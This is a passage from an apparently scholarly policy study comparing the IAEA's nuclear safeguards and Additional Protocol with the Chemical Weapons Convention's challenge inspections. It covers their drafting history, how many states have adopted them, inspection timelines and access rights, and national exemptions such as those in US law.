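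South Africa gave the IAEA a chance to see how much inspectors could learn with wide access. It joined the NPT in 1991 after years of running enrichment plants outside safeguards, and the IAEA's General Conference asked Blix to verify that its declaration was complete. Inspectors investigated an abandoned facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site and a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs. Their questions contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. It then let inspectors visit any relevant location and interview former staff. The IAEA found no sign that the declaration of nuclear material was incomplete. Because South Africa had chosen to cooperate, the case is poor evidence of how inspectors would fare in a country that had something to hide.

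### Proposals that went beyond existing agreements

In January 1992 the secretariat proposed that states report all exports, imports and production of nuclear material, including ore concentrate, and also report trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors would check that imported equipment had reached the declared facility and remained in use there. These measures would have addressed several gaps that Iraq had exploited.

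Most Board members were willing to report trade in nuclear material but resisted much of the rest of the proposal. Japan opposed the equipment measures because they would require significant changes to national law. Russia, China and the United States doubted that the extra verification would achieve enough to justify its cost. Canada welcomed Blix's decision to postpone verification. When the United States suggested using lists that groups of exporting countries had drawn up, Mexico said that this would endorse a small group's guidelines without regard for importers. Belgium had reservations about including dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, because the list would demand so much technical expertise. Blix responded by asking how much governments were prepared to pay for confidence that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

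In early 1993 the Board accepted a voluntary scheme under which states would report exports and imports of nuclear material and exports of specified equipment. The scheme did not cover production or equipment imports, and it gave inspectors no additional access. France had argued that better information on ore concentrates might have prevented what happened in Iraq, but many governments were reluctant to report production. China, Mexico and Algeria objected that the name "universal reporting system" was misleading for a voluntary arrangement, and the chairman changed "system" to "scheme". Developing countries insisted that any change to the equipment list should need the Board's approval, whereas the United States had wanted changes to take effect automatically unless a government objected.

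The secretariat also drew ideas from the CWC, which had just opened for signature. The Conference on Disarmament had agreed on the CWC's inspection rules by consensus, so governments might accept similar rules for nuclear inspections. In February 1993 the secretariat suggested borrowing five of them. States would open locations and records beyond those in existing agreements, make sampling easier, and accept any inspector the Board had approved, with a right to object later. They would also grant inspectors multiple-entry visas automatically and let them use their own communications equipment.

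Two months later an advisory group of safeguards experts went further and recommended that the IAEA model visits to suspected undeclared facilities on the CWC's rules for challenge inspections, including managed access. The United States supported this, but other governments did not. India said the chemical treaty was still in its infancy, Algeria said it differed too much from nuclear safeguards, and Mexico said its legal framework was not directly applicable. Some of the unease was about the direction of reform more generally. Germany worried that the IAEA would look like an "international police force", and India feared "police on the prowl".

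India had a point about the treaty's age, since nobody had yet carried out an inspection under the CWC. The borrowing also complicates any comparison between the two regimes, because the people who widened nuclear inspections in the 1990s could draw on rules that the chemical negotiators had spent years working out.

### How Programme 93+2 became a protocol

In November 1993 the secretariat told the Board it would spend two years assessing the advisory group's recommendations, a project that became known as Programme 93+2. A small team would study costs, test environmental sampling in the field, and examine surprise inspections and access beyond declared facilities. Governments generally welcomed the programme. Summing up their discussion, the chairman said any new measure would have to be consistent with existing agreements or "freely agreed to by Member States".

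This condition divided the programme into measures that the Board could approve itself, such as sampling at accessible sites, and measures that needed each state's consent. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) explain in the second volume of the history that the secretariat sorted its proposals this way in a 1996 legal analysis. The secretariat put the proposals that needed new authority into a draft protocol.

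The Board gave the draft to Committee 24, which was again open to all member states. It met from July 1996 to April 1997 and, like Committee 22, finished in about ten months. By then governments had argued over safeguards for five years, and the secretariat had abandoned several of its most contentious proposals.

The protocol still widened access. In a state where it is in force, inspectors can visit every building on the site of a declared facility, which would have let them into the other buildings at Tuwaitha. They may also seek access elsewhere in the country to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The state must declare its mines, its nuclear waste, and research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. The protocol also makes visas easier for inspectors to get.

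The protocol kept trade reporting in a much weaker form. It requires reports on exports of specified equipment, but it does not require reports on all imports or give inspectors a system for verifying the trade. The export list is the one the Board adopted for the voluntary scheme in 1993. Rosenthal and colleagues note that a separate list covers the manufacture of equipment, and about half of that list relates to enrichment. For these items a state reports only the scale of its operations.

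The United States had strongly supported reporting of dual-use goods, but the proposal was dropped before the draft protocol reached the Board. The final lists contain no dual-use goods, including those related to turning nuclear material into a weapon. The IAEA therefore receives no regular reports under the protocol on purchases that might show a weapons programme at an early stage, unless the goods were specially designed for nuclear use.

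Governments disagreed partly because the measures would not affect them all equally. The five nuclear-weapon states usually favoured strict measures, although China's position varied, and none of them had to worry much about applying the measures at home. Non-nuclear-weapon states with large nuclear industries did, and many wanted everyone to accept similar obligations. Developing countries feared that stronger safeguards would take money from the technical assistance they received from the IAEA. India, Pakistan and Israel were outside the NPT, and countries in their position mainly wanted to keep any new measures from applying to them.

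The nuclear-weapon states eased the dispute over equal treatment by agreeing to accept some or all of the protocol's measures themselves. China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with non-nuclear-weapon states, while the United States accepted all of them, subject to its national security exception. Rosenthal and colleagues think the Board could not have approved the protocol without these offers.

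They also call American leadership essential. The US Department of Energy funded their work, so this judgement should be treated with some caution, but a paper they cite by Oliver Meier, on German policy, supports it. According to Meier, Germany at first tried to block the initiative by delaying the talks and opposing some of the measures, and changed its position only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. It also helped that Iraq had lost a war and could not influence the IAEA's deliberations, that North Korea was a new worry, and that South Africa, China and France had all recently joined the NPT.

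### Who has accepted the protocol

When the Board approved the protocol in May 1997, no state was yet bound by it. Every existing safeguards agreement was a contract between the IAEA and one state or group of states, so the Board could not change it alone. Pakistan had reminded other members in 1992 that changes would have to be agreed with each state individually. The Board must approve a willing state's own protocol before the state can sign it and bring it into force.

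The process can take months or decades. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* lists states' progress up to the end of 2024. Australia signed its protocol in September 1997 and brought it into force less than three months later. Afghanistan signed its protocol in 2005 and brought it into force the same day. Austria took more than five years after signing, and Andorra took almost eleven. The Board approved a protocol for Algeria in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018 and had still not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

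By December 2021, 152 states had signed a protocol and 138 of them had brought it into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation in Washington. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's Board in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had brought theirs into force that year. If no other state's status changed, the total in force rose from 144 in June 2025 to 146, including protocols in nuclear-weapon states.

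The number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force has grown more slowly over time. It was 85 in March 2009, nearly twelve years after the Board approved the model, which is an average of about seven new states a year. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) gives 134 for the end of 2022, an average of between three and four a year since March 2009. By June 2026 the number had risen to 140, an average of fewer than two a year since the end of 2022.

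Some slowing was inevitable as fewer states remained outside the protocol, but recent additions have also done little to extend it to countries with large nuclear programmes. The only addition in 2024 was Timor-Leste, where the IAEA applies a reduced form of safeguards meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines followed in 2025, then Guinea and Somalia. Guinea, Somalia and Timor-Leste each accepted the protocol along with their first comprehensive safeguards agreement, so none reduced the number of states that have the agreement without the protocol. That number was 46 at the end of 2022 according to the Hiroshima report, and 47 two years later according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

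The states without a protocol matter out of proportion to their number. In March 2009 only six non-nuclear-weapon parties with more than one nuclear facility had not adopted one, including Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran signed its protocol in 2003 and applied it for two periods without bringing it fully into force, then stopped in February 2021.

Brazil says it opposes, on principle, treating a voluntary measure as a standard for the IAEA's safeguards system, Hiroshima for Peace reports. The EU, by contrast, considers a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with a protocol to be the current standard of verification under the NPT. South Africa, which concluded a protocol in 2002, wants every state to join but accepts that the choice is voluntary. The draft final document of the 2022 NPT review conference similarly described joining as a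 sovereign decision and the protocol, once in force, as a legal obligation.

Brazil's position is legally sound because the NPT does not mention the protocol and the Board created it on the understanding that states could refuse it. But refusal limits what the IAEA can tell other governments. If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol, the IAEA can eventually reach its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country has remained in peaceful activities. Even then the evaluation is slow. In its report for 2025, the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still working on 63 others that had accepted the protocol.

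Other governments can press a state to accept a protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some states ratify one to meet other states' conditions for peaceful nuclear cooperation. Saudi Arabia has not signed a protocol, and its crown prince has said that the country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. The United States could have made the protocol a condition of its proposed nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia, but the planned text does not require it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" for that agreement and said that Saudi Arabia might accept a protocol in the future.

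## What inspectors may see under each regime, right by right

Under both regimes, a government first reports what it has, and inspectors check the report on routine visits. The CWC requires a declaration once a plant makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Nuclear safeguards track nuclear material from one plant to the next.

### Chemical declarations and plant visits

A state that joins the CWC has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and weapons plants it has. Inspectors then monitor all of them until the state has destroyed them. Ordinary industry needs different rules, because many countries have thousands of chemical plants and almost none of those plants make weapons.

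The Verification Annex therefore sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 lists warfare agents and close precursors with hardly any other use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 lists chemicals industry uses in moderate amounts, and Schedule 3 lists those it makes in bulk. The annex also covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. The thresholds below are yearly amounts.

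| Chemicals | Example | Declaration required | Routine inspection possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | All permitted facilities, except laboratories making under 100 grams | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
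| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume a chemical, while the Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and at least 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants.

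The thresholds spare small firms but leave a good deal of industry unchecked. A company that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year declares nothing. One that makes 150 tonnes files a declaration, but routine inspectors have no right to visit and check it. In both cases, only a challenge inspection is compulsory.

### The nuclear material account

Under INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, inspectors aim for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The text the IAEA published defines neither "timely" nor "significant", so the agency had to set the numbers itself. It treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that amount within one month if the material is ready for weapons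 use, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it would need further enrichment or time in a reactor.

Inspectors check the balance separately for each material balance area, which may be a whole plant or part of one. If an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, its books should show 105 kg. If a physical count finds 104.6 kg, the missing 0.4 kg is called material unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error explains it.

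That judgement becomes difficult at large plants. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. The model agreement therefore has inspectors use seals and cameras as well as measurements.

State reports alone are also too slow to meet the detection goals. Under the IAEA model, a state has 30 days after the end of each month to report that month's changes. If a plant moves plutonium on the first of the month, the agency may not learn of it until about 60 days later, twice its one-month goal. Inspectors therefore have to visit to detect such changes in time.

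How often they may visit depends on a unit called the effective kilogram, which weights material by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent counts as only 1.6. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger facilities that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly ceiling is

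30 × √E person-days,

where E is the facility's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The ceiling for such a facility never falls below 450 person-days. At E = 400 it is 600 person-days, whereas a reactor is allowed only 50. A person-day is up to eight hours of access by one inspector. The agreement also tells the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum that works, so the agency cannot treat these ceilings as targets.

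Once the IAEA and the state have agreed on the strategic points, routine inspectors may go only to those points and to the accounting records. They give 24 hours' notice at the more sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits without warning. They can take their own measurements, check the operator's instruments and obtain duplicate samples.

INFCIRC/153 also contains an exemption with no counterpart in the CWC. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not prohibit, such as a submarine reactor. It must tell the IAEA how much material is involved and promise not to make weapons with it, but the agency has no right to classified information about the project. Under the CWC, even the Schedule 1 chemicals a state uses to test gas masks remain open to inspection.

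### What the Additional Protocol adds to a declaration

The Additional Protocol requires information about the industry around the nuclear material. Under the IAEA (2026) version of the model text, a state must describe every building on the site of a declared facility and provide a map. It must also report any location with more than ten tonnes of uranium, or twenty tonnes of thorium, that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. The undeclared ore concentrate that Iraq produced at Al Qaim was more than ten times the reporting threshold for uranium.

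Thirteen EU states and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, signed a protocol with the agency in 1998 that follows the model closely. That protocol, the IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), also requires each state to send in its plans for developing its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. The duty to declare research without nuclear material applies in full only to work that the state funds or controls. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort", and only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. The IAEA can also ask what goes on at a place outside a declared site if it suspects a connection with the site.

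States must provide most of this information within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it by 15 May each year. They must report exports of listed equipment every quarter.

Under the protocol, the IAEA shall not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify these declarations, so inspectors may not work through them item by item. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis written for the US Senate, explains the restriction as part of a balance between better safeguards and undue interference with legitimate activity. It describes the declaration mainly as a reference that the IAEA can compare with information from other sources, including other governments. A false entry may therefore go undetected for years if no other information contradicts it. But a state planning a secret programme has to give a longer and more detailed account,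 and a satellite image or trade record could contradict any of the extra items.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how a government can request an inspection of another party it suspects of a breach. The government can first ask the OPCW's Director-General whether inspectors are ready to leave at once. Its formal request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of site, and the provision it thinks that state has broken. It must also include the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the request.

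The accusing government can leave the exact location out of its request, as long as the host receives the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at the point of entry. This keeps the host's warning short even if the diplomatic paperwork takes longer.

The Executive Council can then stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. Under Article IX it may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote against the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council is split or does not meet in time, the inspection goes ahead.

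The inspectors are specially designated for this work, and none is a national of either state. The following limits apply at an undeclared site from the moment the team reaches the point of entry.

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host has begun recording vehicles that leave the requested area |
| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
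| 36 | The host has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | The host has given access inside the requested perimeter |

The 108 hours appear to be the 36 hours allowed for the journey plus the 72 hours the two sides then have to agree on the perimeter. If they still disagree, the host's version becomes final. Its perimeter should contain the whole requested area and stay close to the requested line, for example by running a short, uniform distance outside it.

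The inspectors may start work before the argument ends, even if the host delays their entry for three days. As soon as they reach the perimeter, they may photograph and log traffic at every vehicle exit, and may go to any other part of the perimeter, under escort, to check for further exits. They may also take wipes and samples of air, soil or liquid waste in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

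The exit checks have gaps. Inspectors may examine vehicles that leave, but the host can limit what they see, and they may not search people or private passenger cars. Papers or a small sample could therefore leave in someone's bag, though a bulky reactor vessel would be hard to remove. The host also has at least 12 hours between notice and the inspectors' arrival, and up to 12 more before it must start its own records of exits. It may therefore not have to tell the inspectors what has left during the first day after it learns the location.

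Inside the site, inspectors have managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, the host must allow them "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches and property rights. The host may cover equipment and use the random selective access that Britain had tested. It may also limit sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. This protects a company's recipes, but inspectors could miss a new agent that is not on the schedules.

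If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item has nothing to do with the suspected breach. For example, it may lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Because the host is only required to make the effort, it can comply and still leave the inspectors unsure.

The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The accusing state may send an observer at its own expense. The observer sees only what the host allows and can make recommendations to the team. A preliminary report is due 72 hours after the inspectors return to their base, and a final report is due within 30 days of the inspection. The report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, so any obstruction becomes part of the findings.

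Inspectors gain access faster to sites that the state has already declared. At a declared commercial plant, the host must get the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of its arrival in the country and give it access after a briefing of no more than three hours.

### A special inspection

A special inspection has no such timetable. Under the IAEA model agreement, the agency may seek one when its information is inadequate or to check a state's report that nuclear material may have gone missing. An inspection is special if it exceeds the normal amount of routine inspection or covers places or records outside routine access.

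The two sides must consult "forthwith", and the IAEA can then obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". Notice of the inspectors' arrival is normally part of the consultation, so the agreement sets no minimum hours of notice. It also sets no time limit on the consultation, so a state that keeps talking does not breach any deadline.

If the state will not agree, it can ask the Board of Governors to consider the matter, or either side can take the dispute to arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Either side may have to wait 30 days for the other's appointment and 30 more for the choice of a chairman before it can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to intervene, so two months could pass before the tribunal exists.

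After a report from the Director General, the Board can bypass this process and demand urgent action, even if a dispute is under way. If the state still refuses, the Board may find that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, and report this to the UN Security Council. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

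The host's consent is therefore necessary in practice, but withholding it has legal consequences. The burden is on the Director General, who needs the support of a majority of governments on the Board before he can turn a request into a demand. Under the CWC, the burden is on the governments that want to prevent an inspection.

Inspectors who get in may use all the routine methods. They can examine records, measure nuclear material, install surveillance and use other techniques that have proved technically feasible. Since the Board's 1995 decision, those techniques have included environmental sampling.

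### Complementary access

The Additional Protocol's drafters chose the term "complementary access" because it sounded less hostile than "special inspection", according to *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004), an analysis of the model text. The protocol lets inspectors visit more places without the accusation that a special inspection had come to imply.

What inspectors may do depends on where they are going. The state has the fewest options at places that contain nuclear material or are close to it, which are the buildings on a declared site, mines and stores of unprocessed uranium, and closed-down facilities. Inspectors may go to these places to check that nothing undeclared is there, except at closed-down facilities, where they check only that the plant is out of use. They need no evidence of wrongdoing. Hirsch reads the state's duty to admit them as absolute.

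Inspectors have less access to workshops and laboratories that the state has declared but that hold no nuclear material, such as a factory that makes centrifuge rotors. To get access, the IAEA must have a question about the declaration or have found an inconsistency in it. If the state is "unable to provide" access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. Hirsch explains that the drafters meant "unable to provide" to cover only cases where access would violate a fundamental law, such as the state's constitution. On this reading, a government cannot keep inspectors out by passing an ordinary statute.

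Finally, the IAEA may pick any other location in the country, including one the state has never declared. It again needs a question or inconsistency to resolve, and at first its inspectors may only collect environmental samples. If the laboratory results do not resolve it, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot give access must try to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or in some other way. Hirsch notes that this makes privacy a weak excuse, because a state can hardly claim that every neighbouring plot is off limits too.

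The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors will do. If inspectors are already on a declared site for a routine visit, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Hirsch traces this rule to Iraq's hidden laboratories at Tuwaitha. Access takes place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise.

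When the agency has a question about a declaration, it must give the state a chance to explain before asking for access, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it cannot draw conclusions until the state has had that chance.

The protocol also lets a state request managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help others build weapons, but the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is present. These grounds do not include national security, so the protocol is stricter than the CWC, which allows every host to shield things for that reason. The United States has a national security exception in its own protocol and alone decides when it applies. It also has an extra right to use managed access for national security, which the State Department points out is not available to non-nuclear-weapon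 states.

The protocol also mentions wide-area sampling, which might locate a secret plant without anyone having to guess where it is, but inspectors cannot use it until the Board approves the method.

### The three procedures compared

The table sets out the rules for a place that routine inspectors cannot enter.

| | Challenge inspection | Special inspection | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
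| Trigger | A request from another party to the CWC | The IAEA finds its information inadequate, or the state reports a possible loss | The IAEA, selectively on declared sites; elsewhere usually because of a question or inconsistency |
| Scope | Any site, public or private | Any extra location or information, by agreement with the state | Any building on a declared site; other declared places; any other location for sampling |
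| Notice | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country's point of entry; access up to 108 hours later | No fixed period | At least 24 hours before access; two hours or less on a site during another visit |
| Sampling | Air, soil, wipes and liquid waste at the perimeter; inside by negotiation | Routine methods, including environmental samples | Environmental samples everywhere; nuclear material itself at some declared locations |
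| Refusal | None allowed, but managed access applies | Possible, until the Board demands urgent action | None on declared sites; elsewhere, if unable, the state must satisfy the agency by other means |

The CWC's 12 hours and the protocol's 24 cannot be compared directly, because the CWC's notice runs only until the inspectors land, while Kerr and Nikitin describe the protocol's as notice before the inspection of the location itself. Under the CWC's minimum notice, up to 12 plus 108 hours, or five days, can lawfully pass between warning and entry at an undeclared site.

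### One building under all three procedures

Suppose satellite images show a new windowless building on an industrial estate, a few kilometres from a declared research centre. It has heavy ventilation and its own power supply. The government calls it a warehouse and has not declared it under any treaty. Another government has intercepted an order for specialised equipment addressed to the building. Inspectors' options would depend on whether they suspect nerve agent or uranium enrichment.

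If the other government suspects nerve agent, it can demand a challenge inspection. Suppose the host learns the location at 8 a.m. on Monday and the inspectors land at 8 p.m. that day. The host must start recording vehicles leaving the site by 8 a.m. on Tuesday and bring the team to the perimeter by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. If the host takes all the time it is allowed, the inspectors first enter at 8 a.m. on Saturday and can stay until the evening of the following Tuesday.

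A guilty host would use Monday to remove whatever fits into a truck. Production equipment is harder to take out in a day, and nerve agents leave traces in drains, filters and soil, so the right to sample from Wednesday matters. The host might propose a perimeter around the whole estate to make the inspectors sample further from the building. They could object that it is too far from the requested perimeter, but after 72 hours the host's perimeter would become final, and they would have to rely on the access inside it that is due at the same time. Once inside, they might find machinery under covers. If the host refuses to lift any of the covers and offers no convincing substitute, the inspectors cannot compel it to, but they will record the refusal in their report.

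If the IAEA suspects that a building is being used for enrichment, and the state has no Additional Protocol, the agency has to rely on a special inspection. The Director General first asks the government about the building. If the government says it stores textiles, he can call the answer inadequate and propose a visit, but the state then has no deadline for accepting. It might agree within a day, or it might ask for the evidence, offer a tour of a different building and then send the dispute to the Board.

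The Board would have to decide whether the intercepted order and the images made access essential and urgent. If it decided that they did, the state would have to open the building at once. If the state refused, the Board could report it to the Security Council, but nobody would have been inside yet. After several weeks of this, the inspectors would be much less likely to find equipment in place than after the five days of a challenge inspection. But uranium particles are hard to remove completely, so samples could still be useful if inspectors eventually got in.

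If the state has a protocol in force, the agency can send a written request for complementary access and have inspectors at the building 24 hours later. It would first have to offer the state a chance to explain, unless it judged that the delay would let someone clear the building. On that visit, the inspectors could only take samples. They could return to look around only if the laboratory results left the question open. A centrifuge hall that had not yet received uranium might produce no suspicious particles. That result would not settle what the building was for, and the agency would have to argue that its question remained unresolved before it could look at the machines.

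Inspectors have much more access if the building is inside the boundary of the research centre. Those already there on Monday morning for a routine visit could ask at 8 a.m. to see it and be inside by 10 a.m., free to look around, take samples and use radiation detectors. The host would have no lawful ground for refusing. If the building were a few kilometres away, outside the boundary, they would get only a soil sample the next day. A government therefore has a reason to put a secret plant outside the centre.

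### The strongest right on each test

The challenge inspection has the greatest reach, because it applies to any site in the country and lets inspectors look as well as take samples at undeclared ones. The special inspection could in principle go as far, and at an undeclared building away from a declared site it permits a fuller examination than the first stage of complementary access. But how far it goes depends on the state's agreement or on pressure from the Board.

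Complementary access is the easiest to start. IAEA staff can request it without a vote, and on declared sites they do not need to suspect anything. The agency also initiates special inspections, but the Director General has to claim that his information is inadequate and may then have to persuade the Board. A challenge inspection can start only after one government accuses another.

Complementary access is also the fastest. Even at an undeclared location it requires only 24 hours' notice, whereas challenge inspectors may wait up to five days to enter. This comparison is a little unfair to the CWC, because its inspectors can begin sampling at the perimeter within 48 hours of the notice and can do more once inside. A government that wanted to catch people at work would still prefer the protocol's rule.

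The challenge inspection is the hardest to refuse at undeclared sites. The host cannot decline it, even for a privately owned building, and 31 governments would have to agree to call it off. Complementary access is equally hard to refuse at declared nuclear sites, and its managed access rules give the host less room to restrict inspectors, because they must still be able to reach credible assurance. The special inspection is the easiest to refuse, although it is the only one of the three whose text sets out how a refusal can lead to a binding demand by the agency's own Board.

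Challenge inspections also bind the most states. All 193 parties to the CWC, including the five nuclear-weapon states, accepted them on the same terms when they joined. Special inspections are available wherever a comprehensive safeguards agreement is in force, including in the 47 or so states that have one but no protocol. In those states, a special inspection is the IAEA's only legal way into a building that the government has not declared, though it is the slowest and most easily contested of the three procedures.

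## How the rules were narrowed and widened after entry into force

A government that had accepted the CWC's inspection rules could still limit them at home. The United States did this on 21 October 1998, less than eighteen months after entry into force, in the law Congress passed to carry out the convention.

### The American exemptions

Governments need such laws because a treaty binds states, while many of the plants that inspectors visit belong to companies. The American law, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, makes it illegal for anyone to wilfully refuse entry to an authorised inspection. But its next section lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security.

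The president's power to refuse a challenge inspection conflicts with Article IX, which bans such refusals. A refusal would be legal under US law, but the United States would still be in breach because a government cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

Jonathan Tucker, an American chemical weapons specialist, considered this the most damaging of three exemptions. In his 2001 assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, he also objects to the second, which sharply limits the number of American plants subject to declaration and routine inspection. The third forbids inspectors to send samples to any laboratory outside the United States.

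The US ban on exporting samples matters most when a test at the site is inconclusive. The convention then has inspectors divide the sample between at least two outside laboratories, which can use more techniques and find smaller traces. Matching results from different countries are also more convincing than a result from the accused state's own territory. In *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, Tucker traces the export ban to a condition that the Senate attached to ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

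The law also requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant before a challenge inspection if the site's owner withholds consent, and a judge must find probable cause to issue one. The convention's annex allows for constitutional limits on searches, so asking for a warrant is not in itself a breach. But an accusing government does not have to prove probable cause to the OPCW, and its evidence might be too weak or too secret to satisfy an American judge. Under the U.S. Code, the notice to the owner must also include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accusing state has supplied, so a government that relied on an informant might hesitate to share much.

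Other provisions are milder. An FBI agent must accompany most inspection teams. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join them, presumably to reassure companies that a weapons inspection will not lead to fines for unrelated violations. Inspectors may not look at pricing, research or personnel data unless the convention requires it.

Supporters of the exemptions wanted to protect military and commercial secrets. Managed access already allowed this, but it requires the host to answer the inspectors' question by other means, which the presidential power does not.

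### How other governments responded

Before the law passed, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, predicted that other countries would use any American exemptions to refuse a challenge inspection requested by the United States or to obstruct testing abroad. The Congressional Research Service (2002) later reported that the convention's supporters had the same worry.

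India adopted similar provisions in August 2000. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets the government deny an inspection that it considers to be against the country's security or economic interests. This power applies only to chemical weapons production facilities, so it covers fewer places than the American one, though the economic ground makes it easier to invoke. The choice of facility is odd, because inspectors are supposed to monitor these plants continuously. The chapter *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture* bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside India and lets them carry out a challenge inspection of any facility or location.

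Tucker says that India copied the American rule on samples, and the similar wording and short interval between the two rules support his claim. He also reported in 2001 that Russia had taken steps towards similar exemptions. India might have wanted these powers anyway, but the American law made it much harder to criticise India for adopting them.

A separate dispute arose because the United States did not declare its chemical industry until May 2000, three years late. Until then, the OPCW could not make routine visits to American companies, and European plants received most of the inspections instead. In 1999, according to Tucker, European states refused to accept any more until the United States complied. Iran was also late with its declaration and could point to the American delay.

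Gaps in national law can also limit inspections, because a government may be unable to make a private company cooperate. According to the OPCW, by 2024, 192 parties had set up the national authority that the convention requires, but only 140 had a full legal basis for regulations to implement the convention, and ten more had a partial one.

### Narrower rights in practice

Host governments also restricted inspectors without changing any law. In 2001 Tucker reported that American officials drew the boundaries of plant sites so tightly that inspectors could not confirm that banned chemicals were absent. The officials accepted that confirming this was a legitimate aim of the visit, but said inspectors had to identify a specific ambiguity before they could see the rest of a site. The companies were generally more willing to compromise than their government. The OPCW responded by inspecting the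 same companies repeatedly.

The parties collectively approved other limits. A host could keep any recording device that it claimed inspectors had not properly cleared of unrelated data. Before leaving an industrial site, inspectors also had to let officials copy their notebooks and the contents of their laptops and cameras, although the convention protects inspection records from interference.

Sampling is a clearer case, because under the annex it "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 plants. Several governments nevertheless claimed it was voluntary, or allowed only when inspectors had found an anomaly. Tucker found that inspectors had rarely taken samples in the first decade. Cost was part of the reason, since the portable laboratory weighed 1,500 kg with its accessories. Britain allowed sampling and urged others to follow, and the OPCW began an 18-month trial in July 2006 to make it more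 common.

At their first conference in 1997, the parties decided that on-site analysis should normally look only for scheduled chemicals. Inspectors therefore ran their software in a "blinded" mode, which compared each sample with a database of about 2,000 scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. This kept inspectors on routine visits from seeing unlisted agents in a sample, a limit that a host can also impose in a challenge inspection. Tucker argued that the parties could reverse the rule by an ordinary decision, because the convention itself does not require it.

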